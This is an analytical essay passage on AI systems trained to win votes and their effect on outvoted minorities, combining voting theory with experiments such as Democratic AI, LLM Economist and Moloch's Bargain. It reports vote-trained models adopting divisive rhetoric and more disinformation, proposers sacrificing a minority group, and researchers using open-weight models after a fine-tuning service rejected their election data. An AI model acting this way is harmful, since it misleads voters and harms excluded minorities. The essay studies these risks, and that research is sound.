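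A training run could produce unequal responsiveness even without parties. If designers have little data about a minority, their model may predict its votes poorly and treat them as mostly noise, which means a larger s for those voters. Doubling s for an undecided voter halves the value to the proposer of giving him a coin. The proposer would then give the minority less because the designers had less data about it.

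| Reward | Value of one more coin for a voter | Split or project, s = 1 | s = 3 | s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | slope × chance that his vote is decisive | split | split | project |
| Vote share | slope | split | project | project |
| Average welfare, in coins | the same for everyone | project | project | project |

The average-welfare reward does best in this comparison, but it requires designers to measure welfare instead of predicting votes. Using the logarithm of each person's coins would give the poor more weight, and setting a minimum payoff or multiplying payoffs together would give them even more.

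### What a real training run would change

These calculations assume that the designers know how much noise there is, and simulated voters based on language models are likely to have too little. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic survey respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one real European, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with those of the real people. Relative to the variation in human answers, the attributes accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the synthetic answers as in the human ones. Asking the models again produced variation equal to only 12% of what the attributes left unexplained in humans.

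The experiment used attitude questions, not policy votes, and two fairly old models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. If votes follow the same pattern, though, the error is in a harmful direction. A system that trains on voters with noise s = 1, for a public whose real noise is s = 6, will propose the split, expecting 4.99 votes but getting 4.13 on average. Comparing average answers may not expose the problem, because earlier work cited in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that synthetic samples can match human averages while varying too little.

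Real votes aren't independent either. A scandal or a news story can turn many supporters against a proposal at once, so one spare vote offers less safety than it does in the table. A win-seeker whose simulation included such shocks would gain more from building a wide majority.

The formulas also describe the best possible proposal, whereas training moves towards it by trial and error. One popular method, GRPO, generates a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) explains that with a pass-or-fail reward, the system learns nothing from a group in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Taking everything from four people passes 99.83% of the time, so a group of eight such proposals would all pass in nearly 99% of cases. The system could easily stay with that policy even though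 taking from three is slightly safer, or stay with a harmless policy if it found that first. Vote-share rewards give the system more to learn from, since proposals that all pass can still differ in their vote counts.

It also matters that the nine citizens always vote. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) mentions a conjecture by Ely that voluntary voting tends to produce utilitarian choices, because people decide whether to vote based on how strongly they feel. If the conjecture holds, letting the simulated citizens abstain would help a minority facing a heavy loss. However, in Lindbeck and Weibull's version with abstention, parties still favour marginal voters, who are now the people undecided about whether to vote.

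A voter model is least likely to have data on the most harmful proposals, since few people have ever voted on a plan to take everything they own. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) warns that models of human behaviour can perform poorly outside their training conditions, and that people who know their behaviour will be used for training may try to influence the resulting policy. Under a vote-share reward, a well-organized group could do this by appearing undecided and easy to win over, while people who openly and consistently opposed a policy would teach the system to disregard them.

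## Do rival proposals and repeated votes protect minorities?

So far, the proposer has faced a fixed alternative, either the fallback or the common project. In a legislature or an election campaign, opponents can read the proposal and offer their own, and the people left out of the first proposal have a strong incentive to help them. Theorists therefore have good reason to doubt that a bare majority can keep exploiting the same people.

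Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara vote on how to divide 12 coins, and each wants as many as possible. Anna proposes 7 coins for herself and 5 for Ben. Clara, who would get nothing, can offer Ben 7 coins and keep 5. Ben and Clara both prefer this, so it passes. Anna now has nothing, and she can win Clara over in the same way.

| Proposal | Anna | Ben | Clara | Who prefers it to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
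| First | 7 | 5 | 0 | |
| Second | 0 | 7 | 5 | Ben and Clara |
| Third | 5 | 0 | 7 | Anna and Clara |
| Fourth | 7 | 5 | 0 | Anna and Ben |

The fourth proposal is the same as the first, so the three of them could repeat these votes forever. Political scientists call this a majority cycle. Any division of the coins can lose to another. Even an equal split would lose to the first proposal, which Anna and Ben both prefer to 4 coins each.

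If each division lasts equally long, everyone averages 4 coins, an equal share. But at any moment one person has nothing. Waiting for a turn doesn't help if the loss is permanent, for instance if the majority has knocked down the loser's house.

### How far a chain of votes can lead

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that cycles like this one are normal when policies differ in several respects at once, such as several tax rates or several people's shares. A chain of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. The theorem rests on only weak assumptions about what people want, and exceptions arise only under extremely restrictive conditions.

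For nearly any policy that hurts an outvoted minority, some series of votes leads to one that doesn't. But other series lead to policies that hurt the minority, and the person who decides the order of the votes can look for such a series.

Feld, Grofman and Miller found limits on that power in spatial voting, where each voter has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it. Such a group is much easier to move towards the centre of its members' positions than away from it, so plausible sequences of votes will probably end near the centre.

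A minority's share of money is harder to protect in this way. One way to locate the centre is to discard every covered policy. A policy is covered if some other policy beats it and everything that beats that other policy also beats it. Laslier and Picard (2000), in *Distributive politics*, applied this test to the division of a fixed sum under majority rule. The test discards only divisions that leave at least half the people with nothing, so the five-way split, which leaves four of the nine citizens with nothing, survives.

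### Why losers might keep playing

In *Pluralism and Social Choice*, Miller (1983) argued that cycles might be good for democracy. Pluralists, who see politics as a contest among many overlapping groups, had identified patterns of preference that they thought kept democracies stable. Social choice theorists had found that much the same patterns made majority decisions unstable. Miller suggested that both could be right, because a political system may last longer if its policies are easy to overturn.

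People accept a defeat more readily if they might win next time. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* describes a similar argument by the political scientist Adam Przeworski. In a democracy that works well, everyone knows the rules and that another election is coming, but nobody knows who will win it. Today's losers therefore have some incentive to stay and try again.

Miller (1992), *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, gives a short proof that if the majority's preferences contain a cycle, nobody is a permanent loser. A permanent loser is someone who, for any two policies on the ballot, prefers the one the majority likes less. If such a person existed, the majority's ranking would be his own ranking reversed. His ranking contains no cycle, because if he prefers x to y and y to z, he also prefers x to z. Reversing a ranking cannot create a cycle,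 so the majority's preferences would not contain one either.

The proof establishes only limited protection. A person who agrees with the majority about a single pair of policies does not count as a permanent loser, even if neither policy has any chance of becoming law. If voters form two blocs with exactly opposite rankings, there is no cycle, and everyone in the smaller bloc is a permanent loser.

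Grofman and Uhlaner noted that cyclical majorities are almost never observed, even though the theory implies that they should be common. Perhaps party discipline and habit hold real coalitions together. If so, people on the losing side can't rely on a cycle to give them a turn at winning.

Outvoted minorities may still win on other issues. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) gives an example with five voters and three yes-or-no questions. Voters 1, 2 and 3 win the first vote, voters 3, 4 and 5 win the second, and voters 1, 4 and 5 win the third, so every voter wins once or twice. This doesn't require a majority cycle, but the majorities do have to change from one question to the next.

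### Two parties bidding for the same voters

If any platform can lose to another, a rival that can predict a party's promises can beat it. Laslier and Picard worked out how two parties should choose their promises in this situation. In their model, both parties simultaneously announce how they would divide a fixed sum among n people. Each person votes for the party that offers them more, and each party tries to maximize its lead in votes.

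A party dividing a sum among n people plays optimally if it randomizes the shares so that each person's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and 2/n of the total, which is twice the average share. The party cannot choose the shares independently, because they must add up to the whole sum.

Suppose there are nine citizens and 90 coins, and the first party draws each citizen's share at random from between 0 and 20. If the second party offers a citizen y coins, its chance of making the higher offer is y/20, or 1 if y is more than 20. Its expected number of votes is the sum of these chances. Since its offers add up to 90 coins, that sum is at most 90/20, or 4.5 votes. So no set of offers can give the second party more than half the votes on average.

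| Second party's promise | Expected votes |
|---|---|
| 10 coins to everyone | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 |
| 18 coins to five citizens, nothing to four | 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 |
| 30 coins to three citizens, nothing to six | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| 90 coins to one citizen | 1 |

Any coins above 20 are wasted because the party has already won that vote. Laslier and Picard proved that no optimal strategy offers anyone more than twice the average, even if it does not spread the shares evenly between the two limits.

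This only caps what each person can receive, while outvoted people need a guaranteed minimum. The five-way split gives nobody more than 18 coins, so it stays under the cap, but it leaves four people with nothing. As the table shows, it earns exactly as many votes as equal shares do, so a party facing an unpredictable rival neither gains nor loses by choosing it.

Laslier and Picard analysed one optimal strategy to see how much inequality competition would produce. It amounts to seating everyone around a circle and favouring one side at the expense of the opposite side. The direction and degree of favouritism are random. With an average degree of favouritism, the nine citizens might get about 2, 4, 4, 9, 9, 14, 14, 17 and 17 coins.

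Averaged over many draws, the poorest fifth of the people get about 5.3% of the total, the poorest half get 25%, and the richest fifth get about 34.7%. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person in a large group has everything, averages about 0.32, compared with 0.44 for the five-way split. Laslier and Picard conclude that two-party competition produces only a limited amount of inequality. That seems fair as long as the parties keep drawing new divisions, but if one division lasts for decades, a citizen who gets 2 coins from it is left with that small share the whole time.

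### More parties and different goals

Myerson (1993), in *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems*, found reasons to expect more rivals to protect people less well. In his model, candidates make a separate random offer to each voter and must stay within budget only on average. With two candidates, each offer is equally likely to be anything from zero to twice the average. The poorest fifth then gets 4% of the total and the richest fifth gets 36%, close to Laslier and Picard's figures.

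Myerson then compared other electoral systems and found the most unequal promises under voting rules that can guarantee minorities seats in multi-seat elections. When a party can win seats with a small share of the vote, it can concentrate its money on a few people and ignore the rest. These favored minorities can be any voters the party chooses, whether or not they were badly off before.

Giertz used the same model in *Distributive consequences of plurality voting versus proportional representation* to calculate the distribution of income after an election. Inequality rose with the number of parties under both systems, but faster under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most votes wins. For any given number of parties, income was more equal under proportional representation. A contest among ten AI proposers could therefore produce more unequal promises than a contest between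 two.

The outcome also depends on what the parties try to maximize. Laslier (2005), in *Party Objectives in the "Divide a Dollar" Electoral Competition*, considered three groups of unequal size, any two of which can outvote the third. If the parties maximize their expected votes, everyone gets the same on average. If they maximize their chance of winning, people in small groups do better.

For example, groups of four, three and two citizens might have to share 90 coins, with equal shares inside each group. Any two groups have at least five votes, a majority of the nine, so a party that only wants to win values each group's support equally. Each group gets 30 coins on average, which is 7.5 for each member of the largest group and 15 for each member of the smallest. Rewarding a party only for winning can therefore favour a small minority, if that minority can complete a majority and rival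 parties are bidding for its votes.

### Blocs and loyal voters

Minorities lose this protection when one group contains more than half the voters. In *How two-party competition treats minorities*, Laslier (2002) found that vote-maximizing parties treat all voters alike if no group is that large. If one is, each party spends its entire budget on that group.

Suppose five of the nine citizens form such a group, and a party has to promise the same amount to every member. Both parties promise 18 coins to each of the five and nothing to the other four. A party that moved even one coin to the four would offer the five less than its rival and lose all their votes. In the earlier cycle, Clara could escape by buying Ben's support without buying Anna's. Here, the four can't win over one member of the group separately. They would have to outbid an offer to all five that already uses the whole budget.

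The result depends on the rule that everyone in a group gets the same. If a party could offer some of the five more than others, it could break up the bloc and the cycle would return. Parties can often do this with grants and tax breaks, but a law on the official language or public worship usually applies to everyone alike. The danger is therefore greatest when a majority shares an identity and parties can't use the policy to make separate offers to its members.

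In *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, Casella, Laslier and Macé (2016) considered one remedy for the same problem, which is to give each voter a fixed number of votes to distribute freely across several issues. A minority can then regain some power by concentrating its votes on the issues it cares about most. This also creates a game of hide-and-seek, in which the majority tries to guess where those votes will go.

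Parties can exclude people even without a bloc majority. Kovenock and Roberson (2005), in *Electoral poaching and party identification*, added loyal voters to Myerson's model. A loyal voter stays with his party unless the other party offers him sufficiently more. Each party tries to poach some of its rival's loyal voters with generous offers and offers the rest nothing. If these voters would defect only for more than twice what their own party offers, the rival offers nothing to half of them.

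Loyal voters get less from their own party too, since it doesn't have to offer as much to keep them. The stronger a voter's loyalty, the less money he can expect from either side. Committed voters also did badly in Lindbeck and Weibull's model, where the parties were unsure how people would vote. Kovenock and Roberson get a similar result when the parties know every voter's loyalties exactly.

Polarization here means how strong and how evenly matched the two parties' loyal followings are. As it rises, the policy that takes effect leaves more people with nothing. So competition protects minorities least in polarized societies, where people worry most about majority tyranny.

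### A proposer without rivals

All these protections depend on somebody else being able to make a counteroffer. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, studied what happens when one person makes every proposal. In each round, this agenda setter proposes a policy and the voters choose between it and the current default. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and the last round's winner takes effect. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, by contrast, a member who helps vote down a proposal might get to make the next one.

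Ali and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, the agenda setter gets her favourite policy whatever the starting policy, provided that for every other policy there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. Dividing money meets this condition, because she can always take money from one person and share it among herself and everyone else.

Suppose nine citizens have 10 coins each and the agenda setter wants all 90 for herself. She needs five votes in each round, and a penny is enough to make a citizen prefer her proposal.

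| After vote | Citizens with about 10 coins | Agenda setter has about |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 0 |
| First | 5 | 40 |
| Second | 1 | 80 |
| Third | 0 | 90 |

In the first round, she takes everything from four citizens and gives each of the other five a penny. In the second, she takes everything from four of those five. The four who already have nothing vote yes because each gets a penny, and the one citizen who keeps his coins also votes yes. In the third round, she takes that citizen's coins too.

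McKelvey showed in 1976 that shortsighted voters can fall for something like this. Ali and colleagues show that voters who look ahead can too. At the first vote, the citizens know that if they say no, she still has two rounds left, enough to take nearly everything from all but one of them. If they say yes, she can take that last person's coins as well, but five of the others will end up a penny better off than if they had said no. Those five vote yes, even though each of them is about to lose almost 10 coins.

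A higher quota slows the agenda setter down but doesn't stop her unless everyone has a veto. With n voters and a quota of q, she needs n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. In a group of nine, that means three rounds for a quota of five or six, five for a quota of seven, and nine for a quota of eight. The result doesn't apply if all nine must agree.

It also requires a deadline, which budgets usually have. Ali and colleagues point to earlier models in which voters can reopen a decision forever, which severely limits the agenda setter's power. She does best with a moderate number of rounds, so she has an incentive to create a deadline if none exists.

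If a policy involves no money, her power depends on how many separate issues it covers. In the standard spatial model, she can almost always get her way when the policy covers at least three issues, but usually not when it covers one or two. She can therefore gain power by bundling a narrow question with others, including questions voters regard as settled.

### What an AI proposer would learn

The theory's predictions for an AI system depend heavily on the opponent it trains against. Suppose designers use a vote-share reward and a fixed opponent that always proposes 10 coins for each of the nine citizens. If the simulated citizens vote strictly for whoever offers them more, the best reply is to take coins from one citizen and share them among the other eight. This wins 8 to 1 whether that citizen loses one coin or all ten. Under a win reward, the five-way split would do just as well.

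A fixed opponent never changes to attract the voters the system has dropped, so it is a poor stand-in for politics, where a rival party would welcome them. Training against one is an easy mistake, since the current law or last year's budget is an obvious choice.

Training the system against copies of itself brings the rival back. But if each new version only has to beat the one before it, the system may keep going around the cycle, abandoning one group to win over another. The group that is out of favour when the designers stop training will then remain so in the finished system.

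A better method is to train each version against a mixture of all the earlier ones. In a two-sided contest with finite options, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture itself gradually gets close to an optimal random strategy if each new version is a best reply to it. With a vote-share reward and voters like Laslier and Picard's, the system should then rarely promise anyone much more than twice the average.

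However, that protection holds only for the whole mixture. If the designers deploy only the last version, or if a government draws one division and keeps it for ten years, the equal treatment on average disappears. If the simulated voters include a bloc majority that the system can't divide, training the system against copies of itself will teach it to give that bloc everything.

The riskiest arrangement is to make the system the only proposer. A system rewarded only for winning votes has no preferred policy, but designers are likely to want something besides passage, such as lower spending or more revenue for the operator. A system that can plan over several votes before a deadline could then use one majority after another to achieve that goal. Training the system against copies of itself would not be much of a safeguard, because once it is deployed without a rival, nobody can make the counteroffers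 that gave it a reason to spread its promises widely.

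## What have AI systems built to win votes done to the minority?

To test the worry about vote-seeking AI fully, researchers would have to train a system on votes, let the majority's choice bind everyone, and allow the system to leave the losers below the fallback. No experiment so far seems to have combined all three. The closest ones are mostly small, and their models are old. The first, from 2022, used small neural networks built for a single game. The later ones used language models released in 2024 and 2025, which are far weaker than today's best.

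### An investment game with one rich player

Koster and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, called their 2022 project Democratic AI. In their investment game, four people play ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive a smaller, equal amount, such as 2 coins each, though in one version everybody receives 10. Each player privately decides how much to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution scheme divides it among the players.

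The researchers tested the AI's scheme against three standard ones. The strict egalitarian scheme gives everyone an equal share of the fund. The libertarian scheme gives each player what he paid in plus 60%. The liberal egalitarian scheme pays each player according to the fraction of his coins he paid in, so a poor player who gives both of his 2 coins earns the same share as a rich player who gives all 10. The table shows what players would have after one round, and adds a fourth scheme that pays only the three poorer players.

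| Scheme | Rich player, if all give everything | Each poorer player, if all give everything | Rich player, if he gives nothing | Each poorer player, if the rich player gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Libertarian | 16 | 3.2 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 6.4 | 6.4 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Poorer players only | 0 | 8.5 | 10 | 3.2 |

The rich player holds 10 of the group's 16 coins. If he pays them all into the fund, a scheme that gives him nothing back can give the others 8.5 coins each. If he pays in nothing, the others can't get more than 3.2 each, however the scheme divides the fund. Keeping the rich player paying in can therefore help a system win the three poorer players' votes.

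Koster and colleagues built the simulated voters by training small networks on data from about 4,000 people in pilot games to imitate how much they contributed. Each simulated player then tended to vote for the scheme that paid it more relative to its endowment. Another network designed the redistribution scheme and adjusted it 10,000 times to win more of these votes. During training, this scheme competed against the liberal egalitarian scheme, which had won a simulated tournament. The researchers tested the result in games with new people, added those games to the data and repeated the process.

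In the final tests, people played under the AI's scheme and one rival scheme, then voted between them. The AI's scheme won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian scheme, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal games, where the poorer players had 2 or 4 coins, it got 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian scheme.

The winning scheme paid people roughly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that it helped the poorer players at the rich player's expense. Even so, the rich player could opt out and keep all 10 of his coins in any round, a protection that no scheme could remove and that taxpayers don't usually have.

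Koster and colleagues describe the vote as majoritarian, but the majority's choice did not automatically take effect. After voting, the players had four more rounds under one of the two schemes, and each scheme's chance of being selected equalled its share of the votes. Three votes out of four gave a scheme a 75% chance, and a fourth vote raised that chance by as much as the third had. The system's training reward was also based on vote share, so the experiment can't show whether a system rewarded only for winning would stop seeking votes once it had a bare majority.

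### What the self-interested players changed

The researchers also trained a second system, replacing the imitations of people with self-interested simulated players. Each player used the exact redistribution scheme to adjust its contribution every round in whichever direction would raise its own immediate return. According to *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of the same work, these players and the imitations voted by the same rule, which the researchers had derived from human votes. Both systems were also trained with the same reward, so they differed only in their model of how people contribute.

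When endowments were unequal, the second system paid most of the fund to the three poorer players and little to the rich one. When real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing. The fund shrank, which hurt the poorer players too. Of the 736 people who tried both schemes, 57.2% preferred the first.

The voting rule itself gives a system an incentive to favour the poorer players. Because the rule measures payouts relative to endowment, an extra coin counts as half an endowment for someone with 2 coins and as a tenth for someone with 10. If both players are equally undecided, the coin raises the poorer player's chance of voting yes five times as much, and there are three poorer players. The first system had the same incentive, but it had trained on players who contributed as humans do, so it presumably learned how much it would lose by neglecting the rich player. The designers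 therefore had to predict both how people would vote and how they would behave beforehand.

The overall result hides a lot of variation, though.

| Coins for each poorer player | Votes for the system trained on imitated humans |
|---|---|
| 2 | 55.4% |
| 4 | 51.4% |
| 6 | 66.7% |
| 8 | 64.5% |
| 10 | 47.9% |

Each row is based on about 150 votes. The rich player controls the largest share of the group's money in the first two rows, so his refusal to contribute should do the most damage there. Yet the first system won only 53% of the votes in those two rows combined. The other voters chose the scheme that neglected the rich player, perhaps because some of the poorer players did well enough from a bigger share of a smaller fund.

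The rich player had some protection because the majority needed his money. Many outvoted minorities have nothing similar to withhold. People on disability benefits and householders under a new flight path can't make the rest of the country poorer by refusing to cooperate. So a more accurate model of human behaviour would not give a vote-seeking system this reason to treat them well.

Koster and colleagues also compared the AI with human referees. They trained 61 former players for up to an hour to redistribute the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In games where the poorer players had 4 coins, 62.4% of voters preferred the AI's scheme to the human referees'. The referees were less willing than the AI to give the rich player a low payout, and they rewarded the poorer players too little for contributing generously. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences lost the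 referees votes.

A questionnaire in the preprint suggests that voters mostly considered their own interests. The best predictor of a player's vote, by a wide margin, was which referee he thought would make him better off. Adding other players' payouts to the statistical model of voting worsened its fit. People in the bargaining experiments also cared mainly about their own shares, so the rich player probably couldn't rely on the others' sympathy.

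### The authors' warning and their critics

Koster and colleagues warned that their method could inherit democracy's tendency "to enfranchise the many at the expense of the few". They thought the problem was less serious in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged in real income distributions. That is true of income, but many outvoted minorities are poorer than the majority, and they never tested a group with three rich players and one poor one.

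In such a group, the poor player would have only 2 of the 32 coins, so the others would lose little if he stopped contributing. He might still do well under a vote-share reward, because one coin would greatly raise the chance of winning his vote. Under a win reward, the three rich players' votes would be enough, so the system would gain little by paying him anything.

Koster and colleagues suggest changing the training objective to protect minorities, much as laws do. The preprint mentions constraints that encourage fairness or protect specific groups, without endorsing them. The researchers had already built in one such protection by making the system treat all four seats alike, so it couldn't learn a rule such as "never pay Player 2". But it had data on how many coins each player had received, and the second system still neglected the rich player. Hiding people's names from a system does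 not protect a minority that it can identify by other characteristics.

Another objection is that none of this is democracy. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh describe the method as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. They argue that democracy also needs political leadership, organized groups that speak for parts of the public, and deliberation. People may change their minds when they deliberate, but a system that looks for the most popular policy takes their preferences as given.

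This is partly a dispute about a name, but the missing deliberation matters for minorities. The rich player could respond to a bad scheme only by contributing less and voting against it, and had no chance to persuade the others that it was unfair. But talking doesn't always help. In bargaining experiments under majority rule, players used private messages to undercut one another, which left the excluded players worse off.

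In 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the Democratic AI researchers, accepted much of the criticism. They wrote that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy, and that simple majority rule risks disenfranchising people with legitimate minority views. They also described a newer method that starts with a random scheme and improves it through about seven cycles of human votes and retraining. The resulting scheme was more popular than strong human-designed ones. But the method doesn't need researchers to choose rival schemes, and the preprint had presented that choice as one way for humans to stay in control.

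### Language models that elect one another

In Democratic AI, people judged the finished scheme. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates a whole society with a small language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each worker is a copy of the model with a prompt describing a person, such as a teacher who supports redistribution or an entrepreneur who resents taxes. The workers choose how many hours to work. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue.

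In most of the experiments, the planner tries to maximize a weighted sum of the workers' welfare. In the voting version, candidates publish their reasoning and a tax plan each year, and the agents elect a planner by majority rule. In one sample platform, the candidate reasons that founders will support lower middle-bracket rates and a research rebate, while teachers won't oppose a modest increase at the very top. This is the kind of coalition plan Riker described, although nobody had trained the model to win elections. As in *Large Legislative Models*, the agents learn only from the record in their prompts.

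In a run with three agents, two repeatedly elected each other, and the third agent's utility stayed about 25% below theirs. Karten and colleagues call this a "tyranny of the masses". In the theory of majority cycles, the third agent could have won over one of the other two with a better offer, as Clara did with Ben, but in this run the two kept electing each other.

The result is suggestive, but it comes from a single run with three agents. The 25% gap is measured against the other two agents, so it doesn't show what the third would have had under different taxes. The workers differ in skill and in their attitudes to tax, so some of the gap might have existed without any elections. The run therefore doesn't establish that the majority pushed the third agent below its fallback.

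In a run with 100 agents, by contrast, the leader changed almost every year, and each new planner reset the taxes. Total welfare jumped when a good plan won and drifted when a bad one did. Karten and colleagues conclude that elections can sometimes do better than a fixed tax schedule because they keep introducing new policies.

The two runs differed in how the workers valued income and taxes as well as in the number of agents, so the contrast between them may not mean that larger societies protect minorities better. Frequent changes of leader also don't guarantee that different people lose each time. If successive planners all raised the same people's taxes, those people would lose every year, and total welfare could still follow the same path.

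Language models sometimes elect leaders who favour the whole group over a faction. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) describes agents that harvest a shared resource and must avoid exhausting it. Some agents run as candidates, each with its own persona, and propose rules for everyone; the one with the most votes wins. The agents most often elected candidates who aimed to maximize the whole group's reward, and groups with elected policies had the highest welfare and survived best.

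This is encouraging, but the agents had a strong common interest, since everyone suffers if the resource runs out. The situation is more like the common project than the five-way split. The measures of success also cover the whole group, so they might not show if one member did badly under a successful policy.

### Three representatives and one final offer

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Fuad Ali, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of voting rules. (The work on agenda setters is by a different Ali.) In each game, three copies of a language model represent three groups, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One copy chooses the final offer, and then all three vote. If the offer fails, every group gets its fallback payoff.

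The first experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In each of 12 games with conflicting interests, only one of the eight available plans would make all three groups better off than the fallback. Ali ran each game twice under majority rule and twice under unanimity, letting the proposer read the other representatives' messages in one of the two runs. This gave 24 final offers under each rule.

| Voting rule | Final offers | Passed | Passed at one group's expense | Passed with all three groups gaining |
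|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 24 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Unanimity | 24 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Under majority rule, every plan that passed left one group below its fallback. These are some of the most direct observations of this harm, because the fallback is explicit and the loss is measurable. In six other games, where the groups' interests agreed, the representatives adopted the best plan every time under both rules. So the model could find a plan that suited everyone when no group had a reason to prefer a different plan.

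Requiring unanimity prevented the harm mostly by preventing change. In 22 of the 24 cases, all three groups ended up with the fallback even though a plan that was better for everyone was available. The proposers put that plan to a vote only twice, and the other representatives never nominated it in their counteroffers.

Ali's proposers were trying to maximize their own group's payoff and needed votes only for that purpose. They are more like the human proposers in bargaining games than like a system rewarded for winning, which has no group of its own to enrich. The experiment shows what language models do when they act for one group and need only a majority. It covers only 12 conflict games with one model, and the two message conditions don't make them 24 independent games.

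### Telling the proposer how many groups would gain

Why did so few good plans reach a vote under unanimity? In a follow-up, Ali used Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and simpler menus of four plans. The representative whose group stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could first make a public request. One game had these payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group | Total |
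|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Offered plan | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |

The proposer needed all three votes but offered a plan that would have left the requesting group 9 points worse off. That group's representative voted no, so everyone got the fallback. This was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because the other compromise would have given the proposer's group 57 points instead of 41.

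Under majority rule, the same offer would have passed with the same votes. The offered plan also has the highest total payoff, so a system rewarded for total payoff would choose it too. The requesting group would lose 9 points under either objective, although two other plans would have made all three groups better off.

Ali then tested whether it helped to show the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan. In each of 60 games, two copies of the proposer saw the same payoffs, the same request and a reminder that they needed three yes votes, but only one copy saw the counts. All three groups gained in 31 games with the counts and in 6 without them. In 26 games, all three gained only with the counts, and in one game only without them.

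The counts had a large effect, even though the proposer could have worked them out from the payoffs. But two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them half the time. The model did about that well with the counts and much worse without them. Putting the requested plan to a vote would have offered everyone a gain in all 60 games.

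The voters were much more predictable. Across both versions of the 60 games, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the requesting group's representative rejected all 83 that would have harmed its group. Their decisions were easy because they saw a direct comparison of their own group's payoffs. Real voters often have to work out for themselves whether a policy would harm them.

Ali did not test the counts under majority rule, where they could work quite differently. A proposer who needs all three votes has to look for a plan marked "3", but one who needs only two can use the counts to find plans that sacrifice one group and still pass. More capable models may widen this difference. A proposer that predicts votes well should stop making offers that fail under unanimity, but under majority rule it should also be more reliable at finding plans that win at a minority's expense.

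### Models trained on winning speeches

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the results of simulated elections. The models wrote campaign speeches but did not propose policies. Each model wrote two speeches from a real candidate's biography, with instructions to stay faithful to it. Twenty simulated voters chose between the speeches, and the researchers trained the model on the one most voters preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the voters thought of the speeches.

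This training is close to a win reward, because a speech that wins 11 of the 20 votes becomes a training example just like one that wins all 20. In the first method, the model learns nothing about why the other nine voters disliked the speech. The second method includes their objections, but the model still learns to write only the speeches that the majority preferred. However, this training differs from a direct vote on policy, because a speech can win votes without changing what anybody receives.

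The trained models won between 52.4% and 54.9% of the votes against their untrained versions. The share of their speeches with populist language also rose, from about 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama. In one example, training turned a vague patriotic line into an attack on a particular group. The untrained model called the candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions described him as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

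The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these numbers come from different models. Llama gained 4.9 points of vote share with an 8.5% rise in populist rhetoric, while Qwen gained only 2.4 points with a 12.5% rise. The increases in populist rhetoric are relative to the starting level, so the 12.5% rise is about three percentage points.

The share of speeches flagged as disinformation also rose, from 5–6% to around 7%. The researchers' test checked for numbers that were not in the prompt, so it could flag a true statistic and miss a lie without numbers. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town, the increase in disinformation disappeared on average. The increase in populism remained, which makes it the stronger finding.

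The simulated voters are another weakness. They all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and their biographies came from a collection that includes fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou tested one of their models' sales pitches on real people, they preferred its writing 56.2% of the time, but nobody knows whether the speeches would have won over real voters.

The experiment measured rhetoric, not what happens to an outvoted minority. Its test for populism looked for charged phrases such as "take back" and did not record whom a speech attacked. The "radical progressive left" may be a large group of political opponents, or even a majority in some districts. Still, training on the majority's choice made divisive language more common without anyone asking for it. A system that wrote both a policy and the speech promoting it could use such language to win support for a policy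 that harms the group the speech attacks.

El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election data as unsafe but accepted the data for sales and social media. Their election results therefore come only from open-weight models, which anyone can download and train without such a check.

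## Do language models trained on pooled preferences override minority views?

Some officials use language models to draft rules and sort comments. The developers of these models typically show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model on many such choices. Pooled preference training treats all the comparisons as if they came from one person.

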